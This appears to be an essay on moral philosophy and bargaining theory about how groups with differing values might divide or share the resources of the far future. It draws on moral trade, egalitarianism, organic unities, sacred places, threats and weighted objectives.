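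For most of the factors people mention, the local product makes more sense. Friendship and happiness enhance each other when the same people have both, and a lonely person gains nothing from friendships in another galaxy. Diversity is different because it belongs to a population as a whole. Forethought gives the example of a future of happy, free clones, which could fall far short of ideal although nothing is wrong with any single life. But half the galaxies have room for great diversity. If they could reach 0.95 on that factor and were perfect otherwise, they would be worth 0.475, only slightly less than the proportional value of 0.5.

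### Separability and conditions on the whole world

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) give a more exact definition of separability, the property that makes shares proportional. A ranking of populations is separable if adding the same extra people to two populations never changes which of the two is better. Total utilitarianism is separable, but average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing, is not, because adding someone with a wellbeing of 5 is an improvement if everyone else is at 3 but not if everyone else is at 8.

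Likewise, a view can be convex across regions of space only if events in one region affect how much another is worth. A useful follow-up to the coin flip is therefore to ask whether the hedonists would value their own galaxies less if they learned what the pluralists were doing in theirs. If not, the hedonists have no ethical reason to consider half the galaxies worth less than 0.5.

Even to a value system that counts only bliss, a larger share may be worth more per galaxy, because a larger civilisation can specialise and trade more and so get more bliss out of each one. Forethought assumes that such advantages level off at large scales. A civilisation with ten billion galaxies presumably has as much specialisation as it can use.

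Whole-world conditions are the clearest source of genuine convexity. To the abolitionists, perfect freedom in their own galaxies does not make up for slavery elsewhere. Other conditions set a threshold. Forethought mentions environmentalist and suffering-focused outlooks on which an outcome might be good only if most of the accessible cosmos remains a nature preserve forever. If "most" means more than half, a 49% share is worth nothing to people with this outlook, while a 51% share is worth as much as the whole.

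However, people with a whole-world condition do not always need territory. A treaty that bans slavery everywhere could give the abolitionists everything they want, even if they owned no galaxies. For them, V(s) measures the value of control without such a treaty, so it can make compromise look much worse than it is.

### Wholes worth more than their parts

A view can also be convex because its holders value large wholes that a half share cannot contain. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, argued that the value of a whole bears no regular proportion to the values of its parts. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little or no value, and that merely being conscious has little value, but that being conscious of a beautiful object is very valuable. Moore called such wholes organic, and philosophers now call them organic unities.

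*Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) collects other proposed examples. Some philosophers think that a life whose days keep improving is better than one with the same days in reverse order, or that a life of varied days is better than endless repetition of one equally good day. Critics reply that variety and progress are useful mainly for their effects, since repetition causes boredom. Another reply is that the parts have no value of their own. On this view, "being pleased" is too incomplete a description to have a value, and only being pleased by some particular thing can be good or bad. The value of a life can then still be a simple sum of the values of these larger parts.

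Even if organic unities exist, most of the standard examples are far too small to affect the division of galaxies. Moore's whole fits inside one mind. So does one suggested by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which knowledge and pleasure might each be worth little alone but a lot when someone enjoys knowing something. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, points out that someone who reads poetry while enjoying a piece of chocolate does not get the extra value, because the pleasure has to be pleasure in the poetry. Hurka also doubts that the combination needs organic value, since pleasure in something worthwhile may be good in its own right and simply add to the total. On either account, half the galaxies can hold half as many of these wholes, so a half share is worth 0.5.

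An organic unity makes value convex in share only if the whole is about as large as the territory in dispute. Someone might see the cosmos as a single work of art and consider half of it no better than half a painting. Or they might care about the shape of all history, so that a decline in the pluralists' galaxies spoils the story of everyone's progress. But Moore's principle also allows a rival's contribution to improve the whole. Heathwood notes that an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. A rival's strange galaxies could likewise improve the cosmos, in which case a half share might be worth more than half as much as a full one.

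### The case against superlinear views

Forethought only briefly mentions views on which value rises faster than resources. It considers them very implausible because they violate separability and are "ultra-fanatical", meaning they imply that a high risk of extinction is worth accepting for a chance to settle space slightly faster.

Separability gives less reason to reject convex views than it seems to, because a view that is concave at large scales also violates it. On such a view, another good galaxy adds less value when many already exist. Anyone who accepts a low upper bound on value has therefore given up separability and needs some other reason to reject convex views.

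The charge of fanaticism is stronger against more convex views. Suppose that settling space faster would bring 1% more resources within reach. On a linear view, this is worth a risk of extinction of up to about 1%. The acceptable risk is about 2% if value rises with the square of resources, about 5% if it rises with the fifth power, and 50% if it doubles with every extra 1%. The charge is devastating against the doubling view, but hardly stronger against the square view than against a linear one.

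Forethought asks how the best achievable value changes as civilisation's total resources grow, whereas in a compromise the total stays the same and one party gets less of it because another gets more. A view can be flat in the total and convex in its share. The abolitionists are as happy with one planet free of slavery as with a billion galaxies free of it, provided nobody lives elsewhere. They would not risk extinction to settle space faster, but half the galaxies can be worth nothing to them if slavery exists in the other half. The argument against superlinear views does not apply to people like this, and there may be many of them.

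### Religious views

Forethought observes that many moral outlooks in history considered it crucial that one particular religion, nation or empire dominate. Whether such an outlook is convex depends on what its holders want. If a missionary faith wants to save as many souls as possible, half the galaxies gives it half the souls, so value is linear in its share. If dominance means having more power than everyone else combined, value jumps near the halfway point. If believers consider false worship anywhere intolerable, they have a whole-world condition.

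It is easy to overstate how strict such conditions are. Extinction has value 0, so believers who also value half the galaxies at 0 must be indifferent between extinction and a future with ten billion devout galaxies and ten billion heathen ones. Few would say they are. Forethought similarly argues that although today's widespread unbelief is a moral catastrophe on most religious views, it does not follow that the world is no better than extinction on those views. A typical believer with a strong preference for unity might value half the galaxies at 0.3 or 0.4, which would make their values convex but far from all-or-nothing.

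### Egalitarian views

Telic egalitarians, who believe that inequality is bad in itself, have a principled reason to care about what happens in other people's galaxies. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), Parfit imagines a Divided World whose two halves do not know of each other, so inequality between them cannot cause envy or oppression. In one version, half the people have a wellbeing of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everyone has 140. People are better off on average in the unequal version. Someone who still thinks the equal version is better must hold the view Parfit calls telic egalitarianism. He thinks its natural scope is everyone who ever lives, including Stone Age hunter-gatherers. With that scope, the view also applies to people in galaxies that other value systems control.

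We can calculate how much this lowers the value of a half share with a formula that Tarsney and Thomas discuss. The formula takes total wellbeing and subtracts the product of α, the number of people, and the average gap in wellbeing between two people. The constant α measures how much equality matters, and it must be below 0.5 because otherwise making someone better off could make the world worse.

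Suppose that the egalitarians give everyone in their share s a wellbeing of 1, and that equally crowded galaxies elsewhere have people with a wellbeing of 0. Two people chosen at random differ by 1 with probability 2s(1 − s), and otherwise do not differ. So

V(s) = s − 2αs(1 − s)

With α = 0.4, half the galaxies is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Value is clearly convex in the share of galaxies, and the egalitarians would accept the coin flip. But because α is below 0.5, a half share is always worth more than 0.25. If the other galaxies were empty, there would be no inequality and half would be worth exactly 0.5.

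Large populations elsewhere reduce the convexity. Tarsney and Thomas prove that egalitarian views of this type come to agree with an additive view when enough people are unaffected by the choice. In the example with α = 0.4, suppose nine times as many beings with a wellbeing of 0 exist far away. Controlling half the future then gives the egalitarians 0.43 of the value of full control. With 99 times as many, it gives them 0.49. Far too few beings have lived on Earth to have this effect on a civilisation that fills billions of galaxies, so the argument requires a very large alien population.

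Some egalitarians, whose view Parfit calls deontic, object only to injustice. They object to the way people bring inequality about, and they see no injustice in an inequality that nobody can do anything about. They could regard their own galaxies as fully just while less fortunate people live beyond their reach, so the value they place on a share of the future could be linear in its size.

### Perfectionist views

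Perfectionists value human excellences such as knowledge and achievement, whether or not anyone enjoys them. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, reports that many perfectionists rank these goods by their extent. On this view, the best knowledge covers many times, places and objects and explains many other facts, as a law of physics does. The best achievements span many times and people and require meeting many smaller goals. A project that united every galaxy might therefore be worth more than two separate projects, each half its size.

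The value the pluralists place on knowledge is little reason to expect convexity, though. The laws of physics are the same in both halves of the universe, and the pluralists can study a galaxy without owning it. Half the resources might be enough to learn nearly everything important, which would make this part of their value concave. The same is true of an outlook associated with Nietzsche, on which what matters is the excellence of the few greatest individuals. One galaxy might give them all the resources they can use.

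Large joint achievements are a better candidate. If the value of a project grew with the square of the number of people who take part, half the galaxies would be worth 0.25 times as much as all of them. But someone would have to explain why doubling a project that already unites ten billion galaxies would make it four times as great an achievement. People admire building a cathedral more than building a shed partly because it takes more people and planning, but it is much less clear that they would admire it four times as much if it took twice as many masons.

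## Dividing the future into separate territories

Dividing the galaxies works best when the groups want different parts of the universe. If a common-sense majority keeps the Milky Way and total utilitarians take every other galaxy, each side gets almost everything it wants. Forethought compares this kind of deal to a multimillionaire trying to buy every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Some museums and sentimental owners will refuse to sell, but the collector can buy most of the coins with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money.

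Suppose the utilitarians make up 1% of the population and start with a claim to 1% of every galaxy, which is worth 0.01 to them. The majority trades them its claim to the distant galaxies for their part of the Milky Way. The utilitarians now have a future worth almost 1 to them. The majority loses almost nothing it cares about, but it also gains very little, so it may demand more, such as a say in how the utilitarians treat the beings they create. A small group can therefore get far more than its proportional share, but only if the majority accepts little in return.

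Other differences between groups also make such deals possible. Some may want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Some may want resources soon, to benefit people alive today, while others may be happy to wait. Groups can also differ in how much risk they accept, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Forethought expects these reasons for trade to persist in a technologically mature society, but trade based on differing forecasts might decline once every investor has a superintelligent adviser.

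### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) studies deals that are possible only because the parties have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for a cause the other cares about more, and each thinks the world is better for it.

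People can trade even when they directly oppose each other on an issue. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, a charity they both like. The deal can work even if each believes their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each would then think the two campaign donations together do as much good as $500 for their own side, so both should agree as long as they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

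After dividing the galaxies, the hedonists and the pluralists could make a deal like Rebecca and Christopher's. If each group was using 5% of its resources to try to convert the other, with no net effect, both could stop and use those resources in their own galaxies. If each side has half the galaxies and values resources linearly, the deal would raise the value of its future from 0.475 to 0.5.

Ord represents every possible arrangement by two numbers, one for how good it is according to each party. A voluntary trade must leave neither party worse off, by their own standards, than if they made no deal. Sometimes no simple option meets this condition. For example, two people might achieve more by working together on one project, but each might think that joining the other's project is slightly worse than working alone on their own. If the opportunity recurs every week, they can take turns.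 If it comes only once, they can flip a coin, or one of them can join the other's project in return for a side payment, such as a donation to a charity of their choice.

Trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats, which Ord calls a problem of factual trust. Neither of them can be sure what the other would have done without the deal, which Ord calls a problem of counterfactual trust. Paul, for example, might have been about to give up meat anyway. Parties can reduce the factual problem with inspections or with deposits that they lose if they cheat, but contracts do little about the counterfactual one. Forethought is more hopeful about factual trust in the far future, because superintelligence might make iron-clad contracts possible.

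Markets for moral trade have had a modest history. During the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites let people in different states swap votes. In Ord's example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state votes for Al Gore, and in return a Gore supporter in a safe state votes for Nader. A later site, Repledge, planned to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before anyone could use it. Ord thinks the potential gains from moral trade are large but doubts they could match those from ordinary trade. Forethought sees potential for enormous gains in the future. These views differ partly because Forethought is considering a future in which people could trade away galaxies they have no use for, which nobody can do today.

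### Sorting near and distant resources

A small model in *Stratified Utopia* shows how much sorting can add. Resources are either near Earth or distant. Someone with mundane values cares 100 times as much about all the near resources as about all the distant ones, and someone with exotic values has the opposite priorities. Let x be the fraction of near resources that goes to the exotic side, and y the fraction of distant resources. The two sides' scores are then

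mundane = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

exotic = x + 100y

| Division | Mundane score | Exotic score | Each as a fraction of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind to each side | 50.5 | 50.5 | 0.50 |
| Near to mundane, distant to exotic | 100 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Near to exotic, distant to mundane | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Each side would score 101 if it had everything, so sorting leaves each with 99% of its maximum. If they start from an equal division, each gains 49.5 points. The author notes that two standard theories of bargaining lead to this outcome. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same proportion of the most it could have gained.

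The gain from sorting requires only that the groups disagree about which resources matter most. It does not require concave values, since neither score flattens out as a side gets more of what it wants. If each side values its preferred kind of resource r times as much as the other kind, sorting gives each side r/(r + 1) of its maximum. That is 0.91 when r is 10 and 0.67 when r is 2. When r is 1, it is 0.5, the same as an equal division.

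The same arithmetic explains why Forethought expects little gain from trade between two linear views that value all places and times equally. Both sides want as much usable matter as possible and don't care where it is, so r is close to 1. Similar values can reduce the gain further. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but serve different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, because no act of worship honours both gods.

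A linear view competing with other linear views will therefore end up with roughly the share it started with. For altruists, that share depends partly on how many other people have linear preferences. People with cosmic ambitions are rare today, and an unusually high proportion of them are altruists, but great wealth could change this. Once people have all the ordinary goods they can use, they may turn to whatever they still want more of, which could be selfish. Forethought's rough guess is that if 1 in N people has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences. For example, if one person in a thousand were altruistic, altruists would be about 1% of the people who want the distant galaxies.

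### How likely is a sorted future?

The author of *Stratified Utopia* gives about a 5% chance that the future will look something like this. The estimate comes from multiplying the probabilities of four premises:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to whoever values them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens | 50% |
| They still want different resources at that time | 45% |
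| The division lasts | 30% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 5.1%. The author calls this multiplication naive and later gives a range of 5–10% in the comments. Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and some premises may make others more likely. For example, unbreakable contracts would help resources reach the people who value them most and also help the division last.

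The argument for the first premise is that very different processes lead to the same result. In a market, people with mundane values sell distant galaxies. In a war, each side fights hardest for the territory it values most. Even a dictator with both kinds of values would use near resources for one and distant resources for the other. The argument about war is the weakest of these. One commenter expected the winner of a war to take everything. That outcome is more likely if the winner wants the galaxies and the loser can no longer defend even its home planet.

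The third premise could fail because people's values change. Someone who tells an AI system to make as much money as possible may start a race for distant galaxies that they never wanted for themselves. Competition for status could have the same effect, since there is no limit to how much someone might need to outdo a neighbour. The author replies that people show off with expensive things rather than heavy ones, and that land near Earth would be far more expensive than distant stars. Other mundane values are tied to particular places, such as Jerusalem or the Ganges, which no galaxy elsewhere can replace for a believer.

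These possible changes give people with exotic values a reason to bargain early. Forethought notes that people who care about both ordinary comforts and altruistic goals might be satisfied with few resources today, because the comforts would give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, they will already have the comforts, and anything they still want could require much more of the universe.

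*Stratified Utopia* rates permanence as the least likely premise. Permanence requires either stable values or an initial division that is hard to reverse. Borders might hold for billions of years if star systems are much easier to defend than to capture. Otherwise, a group whose values change may take the territory it now wants. *Stratified Utopia* also considers dividing time instead of space, with mundane values in charge for the first million years and exotic values afterwards, but rejects this because people would eventually have to give up every home and sacred site.

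Commenters on the essay raised a more basic objection. One said it started from an attractive future and then looked for reasons to expect it, a criticism the author accepted as fair. The same commenter pointed out that some people's ideal worlds are bad by other people's standards. One person may think nature is full of terrible suffering, while another thinks life in an environment managed entirely by AI would be torture. Giving each a territory would leave both horrified by what happens in the other's.

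The author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about scale, so distant galaxies matter to them much more than Earth does. The author had no good answer for someone who cares only about whether any suffering exists on Earth, but thought this case rare. The commenter answered that the main question is how common such conflicts are. That seems right, because the model leaves out how each side feels about the other's territory.

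### Disliking what others do with their share

Earlier, v stood for the value, by hedonist standards, of a future that the pluralists control. If the hedonists think such a future is worse than nothing, v is negative. Let d be the size of the harm, so that a whole future under the pluralists is worth −d. A share s is then worth

V(s) = s − d(1 − s)

to the hedonists. The table shows how this works for different values of d.

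| Harm rate d | Value of half the galaxies | Share needed to do better than extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | any |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 17% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1 | 75% |

At d = 3, splitting the galaxies equally with the pluralists is as bad for the hedonists as leaving a third under pluralist control and the rest empty. The value the hedonists assign is still linear in their share of the galaxies, as the coin-flip test showed earlier. Each additional 1% of the galaxies adds the same amount, (1 + d)%, because it both creates something good and prevents something bad. So a strong dislike of the other side makes all the options worse without making the hedonists more willing to gamble.

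The hedonists therefore have a reason to bargain over what happens across the border. Suppose the pluralists let people suffer painful failures because they think hardship makes achievement worthwhile, and suppose d is 0.4. An equal division is then worth 0.3 to the hedonists. Preventing the worst of the pain would reduce d to 0.1 and make the pluralists' galaxies 2% less valuable to the pluralists. If the hedonists gave them 2% of all galaxies in return, the future would be worth 0.48 − 0.1 × 0.52 = 0.43 to the hedonists. It would be worth 0.52 × 0.98 = 0.51 to the pluralists, slightly more than the 0.5 they started with. Both sides gain because preventing the worst pain matters much more to the hedonists than allowing it matters to the pluralists.

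Such deals conflict with the idea that each group should have the final say within its own territory. Sen (1970) identified the underlying problem in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, using an example in which two people, Prude and Lewd, disagree about who should read the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

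Suppose each man has the right to decide what he reads. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so society ranks nobody reading it above Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so society ranks Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. As Econlib, an online economics library, explains, society's preferences then go in a circle: nobody reading beats Prude reading, which beats Lewd reading, which beats nobody reading.

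If each man exercises his right, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. According to a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on an academic blog, Sen found this troubling because the Pareto principle, which says that an option everyone prefers is better, supports an illiberal outcome. In that outcome, Prude reads a book he dislikes and Lewd gives up one he would enjoy.

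Territories can have the same structure. If two groups care more about each other's laws than about their own, strict self-rule can leave both worse off than a treaty in which each lets the other write one of its laws. The groups can avoid this through moral trade, by freely agreeing to the treaty. But someone then has to enforce it against people who would rather follow their own customs, including people born long after the signing. Forbidding such treaties protects self-rule better but gives up some of the value that both groups could have had.

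### When no amount of bad is acceptable

Some people's objections to what others do don't scale with how much of it there is. The abolitionists described earlier get nothing from a free half of the universe if slavery exists in the other half. A larger territory doesn't help them unless it includes every slaveholder. People with less extreme views can be almost as strict, depending on how they combine goods and bads.

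The difference matters for bounded views, on which there is a limit to how good a future can be. Let g be the amount of good in the future and b the amount of bad, measured so that one unit of each cancels out on a linear scale. Let f be a function that rises steeply at first and then flattens towards a maximum, with a corresponding curve for negative amounts. Forethought distinguishes two ways to use it:

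joint aggregation: value = f(g − b)

separate aggregation: value = f(g) + f(−b)

The joint method subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the limit. The separate method applies the curve to the good and the bad individually before subtracting, so a huge surplus of good can't make up for even a moderate amount of bad.

For example, suppose a common-sense utopia in one star system achieves half of the maximum value, and bads count as much as goods. A simple function with this property is f(x) = x/(1 + x), where x is the number of star systems, with the sign reversed for bads. Forethought estimates that about 10²² stars are within reach. The table shows the value of a future that uses all of them.

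| Amount of bad | Joint aggregation | Separate aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 star system | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 9 star systems | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 10% of all star systems | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With separate aggregation, one bad star system out of 10²² lowers the future's value to just under 0.5, so the future is no longer mostly great. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent. An even smaller bad share of the future is enough if bads count for more than goods, or if there is no limit to how bad things can get. Forethought thinks a meaningful lower limit is implausible because it would imply that, once a world is bad enough, adding vast further suffering is worthwhile to gain a little happiness.

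People who aggregate separately need hardly any territory, since 999 star systems would already give them 99.9% of all the good they can get. Almost everything else they care about depends on what happens outside their borders, so they should be willing to trade nearly all their galaxies for a promise that nobody will create anything bad. But the promise is valuable only if others keep it almost perfectly, and a treaty that prevented 99.9999% of abuses could still allow far more than one bad star system.

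Joint aggregation makes people much more tolerant, up to a point. Suppose the hedonists hold a bounded view of this kind and consider pluralist galaxies bad at a rate of d = 0.2. Their break-even share is one sixth, shown as 17% in the linear table above. Around that share, the value of the future changes gradually on the linear view but abruptly on the bounded view. A share just above one sixth leaves a surplus of good equivalent to many billions of star systems, so the future is worth almost 1. A share just below one sixth leaves an equally large surplus of bad, so the future is worth about −1, or far less if bads have no limit.

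Forethought regards this sensitivity as an objection to joint aggregation. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled out some larger number of happy galaxies, leaving the future no better than extinction, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the future mostly great. It is hard to believe that so small a change could matter so much. Forethought considers separate aggregation more natural, although it gives great weight to tiny amounts of bad. Under either method, then, how much a division is worth to someone with a bounded view who dislikes what others do can depend on a small detail.

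### Sacred places

Disputes over holy sites are the closest thing today to a conflict between groups that can't bear each other's presence. *Stratified Utopia* mentions the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some Jews would mourn if the Temple were never rebuilt, and Muslims would mourn if the al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Both groups want the same small piece of land, so dividing resources by distance doesn't help them.

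Breger (2021) writes that many people on both sides treat sovereignty there as all or nothing. Some believe that the site loses its holiness if a member of the other religion even steps on it. On this view, half the site is worth nothing, and so is the whole site if the other side has a right to enter. In *Holy Places*, a summary of his research, the political scientist Ron Hassner argues that sacred sites are generally indivisible. He concludes that coexistence is possible only where it matters least, since the only exceptions he finds are small folk shrines of marginal importance.

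In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, the anthropologist Richard Sosis disagrees about larger areas. He accepts that sacred spaces with clear boundaries, such as temples and cemeteries, generally can't be divided. Sacred land is different because believers have an abstract idea of it that may differ greatly from the actual territory. They can keep the idea whole while their leaders negotiate over the territory. For example, Israeli governments had long proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel handed over governance of Gaza in 1993 and dismantled its settlements there in 2005.

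Sosis also warns against taking religious rhetoric at face value. Saudi law barred Jews from entering the country on the grounds that their presence would defile it. But during the first Gulf War, the authorities reluctantly admitted Jewish American soldiers, who wore dog tags that read "Protestant B". Offers of money often fail in disputes over sacred values, but Sosis cites research in which symbolic concessions such as apologies mattered considerably. So some whole-world conditions may be less strict than the people who hold them believe, and what those people are offered in return for compromise may need to be a gesture of respect rather than money.

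Galaxies probably resemble Sosis's sacred land more than a temple, since few people are attached to a particular one. Earth is an exception, because many groups with mundane values will want it and each may want to decide how everyone there lives. Their dispute over Earth could be harder to settle than the exotic groups' dispute over all the other planets.

### Threats between territories

A group that cares about what happens outside its own territory is vulnerable to blackmail. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't care about them. Alice can threaten to mistreat a large number of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, she will use those resources for things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably prefer that Alice had never existed, which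 he wouldn't think about an ordinary trading partner.

Dividing the universe can make it easier for Alice to threaten Bob. The same borders that stop the pluralists from interfering in the hedonists' galaxies also stop anyone from interfering with Alice while she builds whatever Bob fears most. She can threaten him without an army if she has her own territory and can convince him that she would carry out the threat.

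A threat that always succeeds never has to be carried out. But Bob may not believe Alice, or he may refuse to pay on principle, and she may then follow through so that people take her next threat seriously. Suppose a fraction q of all resources goes to carrying out threats, and each unit of bad counts w times as much as a unit of good. If everything else goes perfectly, a future on a linear view is worth

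1 − q − wq

Forethought considers a case in which q is 1%. If bads and goods count equally, the future is worth 0.98, so even the worst threats reduce its value by only two percentage points. If bads count 100 times as much as goods, the future is worth −0.01, which is worse than extinction. This weight could have a non-ethical source, since suffering might take far fewer resources to produce than an equal amount of happiness.

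The next table compares different views when 1% of resources goes to carrying out threats. The figures for bounded views use the same function as before.

| View | Bads count as much as goods | Bads count 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Bounded, joint aggregation | about 1 | about −1, or far lower |
| Bounded, separate aggregation | about 0, or far lower | about 0, or far lower |

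The lower figures apply if there is no limit to how bad things can get. The people most exposed to threats are therefore those who give extra weight to suffering and those who don't let goods cancel out bads. A classical utilitarian, who weighs pleasure and pain equally, loses little from a small number of threats. So does someone with an easygoing bounded view who aggregates goods and bads jointly, as long as bads don't weigh much more than goods. This partly reverses the pattern from resource sorting. People who need only a small territory are the easiest to satisfy when there are no threats, but some of them lose nearly everything if anyone carries out even a few.

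Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out, because Bob may keep giving up galaxies to avoid them until he has almost none left. People with scruples are at a disadvantage because they are less willing to make threats. Forethought concludes that preventing such threats could be worthwhile even if it requires large sacrifices, though it has not studied the problem in depth. Little public research exists, partly because writing about threats might encourage people to make them.

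The groups could ban threats when they agree on the division. Existing laws against blackmail and extortion show that this is partly possible, but they don't cover every way of making the world worse by someone else's standards. Alice could threaten to destroy something Bob loves, or to stop producing something good that takes her few resources to make. Forethought worries less about these threats because causing a specific harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources. But it doubts that groups with very different values could agree on a stable legal line between a threat and a hard bargain.

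Trade is difficult to distinguish from extortion because the difference depends on motives. When the hedonists paid the pluralists to reduce painful failures, both sides gained, provided the pluralists really valued hardship. If the pluralists had introduced the practice in order to be paid to stop, the same deal would have been extortion. Ord describes a milder version in which someone who thinks animals don't matter starts eating meat, hoping others will pay him to stop. Ord thinks this could reduce the gains from moral trade but is unlikely to make trade harmful overall, since people would stop offering to pay if they saw that their offers made things worse. That works when the worst outcome is one more person eating meat, but it offers less protection against someone prepared to create a galaxy of suffering to show that they are serious.

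The groups could ban the harm itself, forbidding anyone to create extreme suffering in any territory, whatever the motive. This would protect the views most exposed to this harm, and groups with no interest in creating suffering would lose little. But a majority with the power to enforce such a rule might extend it. Forethought points out that most rich countries criminalise the distribution of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people don't value highly but a minority does, and which are arguably not very harmful to society. The hedonists would have reason to worry, because a majority might forbid them to fill a galaxy with blissful machines.

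## Combining several values in one objective or one society

Dividing territory between groups can't settle every disagreement. Groups that live together on Earth need one set of laws, and groups that jointly create a new kind of being have to agree on its design. They could choose something halfway between their ideals, write a merged objective that gives weight to both, or look for something both already value.

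### Meeting halfway

Suppose the hedonists and the pluralists disagree about one feature of these beings, such as how much of their time they spend in pure bliss. Put the pluralists' ideal at 0 and the hedonists' at 1. A design at distance d from a group's ideal is worth

V = e^(−d²/2σ²)

to that group. This is a bell-shaped curve with a peak of 1 at the ideal. Its standard deviation σ, or width, measures how much error the group tolerates. A design one width away from the ideal is worth 0.61, and a design three widths away is worth 0.01.

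The midpoint is 0.5 from each ideal. The table compares it with an equal division of the galaxies, in which each group uses its own design in its half.

| Width σ | Midpoint design everywhere | Other group's design everywhere | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000004 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

If each group considers the other's half worthless, the midpoint beats an equal division once the width exceeds about 0.42, because the midpoint is then worth more than 0.5. But a bell curve never reaches zero, and if the groups also count the small value of the other half, the width has to exceed about 0.45. Either way, the groups should meet halfway only if their ideals are no more than a little over two widths apart.

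Each further disagreement lowers the value of the midpoint. If the ideals differ by 1 on several features, the midpoint's value is the product of its values on each feature, much like the earlier five-factor product. With a width of 1 and four disagreements, the midpoint is still worth more than an equal division, 0.61 against 0.57. With five disagreements it is worth slightly less, and with ten it is worth 0.29 against 0.50.

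The value of the midpoint also depends on how value falls with distance. If value fell in proportion to distance, as 1 − d, the midpoint would be worth 0.5, the same as an equal division. If value fell slowly at first, as 1 − d², the midpoint would be worth 0.75. If it fell quickly at first, as (1 − d)², the midpoint would be worth 0.25.

Elections provide some evidence about which shape is realistic. Political scientists usually assume that voters' utility is concave in distance from their ideal, so each further step away bothers them more than the last. Oddly, this implies that a supporter of Bernie Sanders should care more about a Republican primary between Donald Trump and Jeb Bush than about a Democratic one between Sanders and Hillary Clinton.

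Conevska and Mutlu (2025), in *When do voters stop caring?*, tested the assumption on anonymised ballots from millions of voters in the 2020 US general election. They used votes on state ballot measures in California and Colorado to estimate how far voters were from each party. In California races between two Democrats, the more conservative voters were, the more often they left the race blank on a ballot they were already filling in. The pattern reversed when both candidates were Republicans. People far from both candidates therefore seemed to care less about the difference between them, which a bell curve predicts but a concave curve does not.

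Kamada and Kojima (2014), in *Voter Preferences, Polarization, and Electoral Policies*, suggest that concave utility suits economic policy but that convex utility may better suit moral and religious issues. In their two-candidate model, platforms converge on the concave issues and diverge on the convex ones. If views about the long-term future are more like religious views than views about tax rates, the midpoint looks less promising. But voters may also skip a race because they know little about the candidates, and the election data support a bell shape but don't show how wide the bell would be for someone's view of the best use of a galaxy.

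### Adding or multiplying

A merged objective doesn't need a midpoint design, because it can recommend dividing the galaxies. Suppose the hedonists get a share s, the pluralists get the rest, and both have linear values. The groups agree to maximise a weighted sum of their two scores, with 51% of the weight on the hedonists' score:

0.51s + 0.49(1 − s) = 0.49 + 0.02s

This total rises with s, so the best division gives the hedonists everything. If the weights were reversed, the pluralists would get everything, and with equal weights all divisions would tie. No choice of weights makes a compromise better than both extremes. This is a simple case of the problem in Cross and colleagues' theorem about trade-offs, where an agent that cares about all the right goods but trades them off at the wrong rates can end up at an extreme.

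Weighted sums are popular, and a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a good reason to use them. If a group ranks gambles by the same axioms as a rational individual, and respects any preference that all its members share, its objective must be a weighted sum of its members' objectives.

The best-known alternative is to maximise the product of the two scores, s(1 − s), which is 0 if either group gets everything and peaks at 0.25 when each gets half. Weights become exponents, so with weights of 51 and 49 the hedonists get 51% of the galaxies. This method also avoids having to compare the two scales. If the hedonists multiplied all their scores by 100, maximising the sum would give them everything, but maximising the product would still give the same division.

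Multiplying the groups' expected values can rank a gamble above all of its possible results, which Harsanyi's conditions forbid. Suppose the groups can't divide the future and have to choose between a wholly hedonist one and a wholly pluralist one. Either future is worth 1 to one group and 0 to the other, so the product is 0. A fair coin flip between them gives each group an expected 0.5, for a product of 0.25. Once the coin has landed, another flip again scores higher than accepting the result, so the groups would have to commit in advance to the first one.

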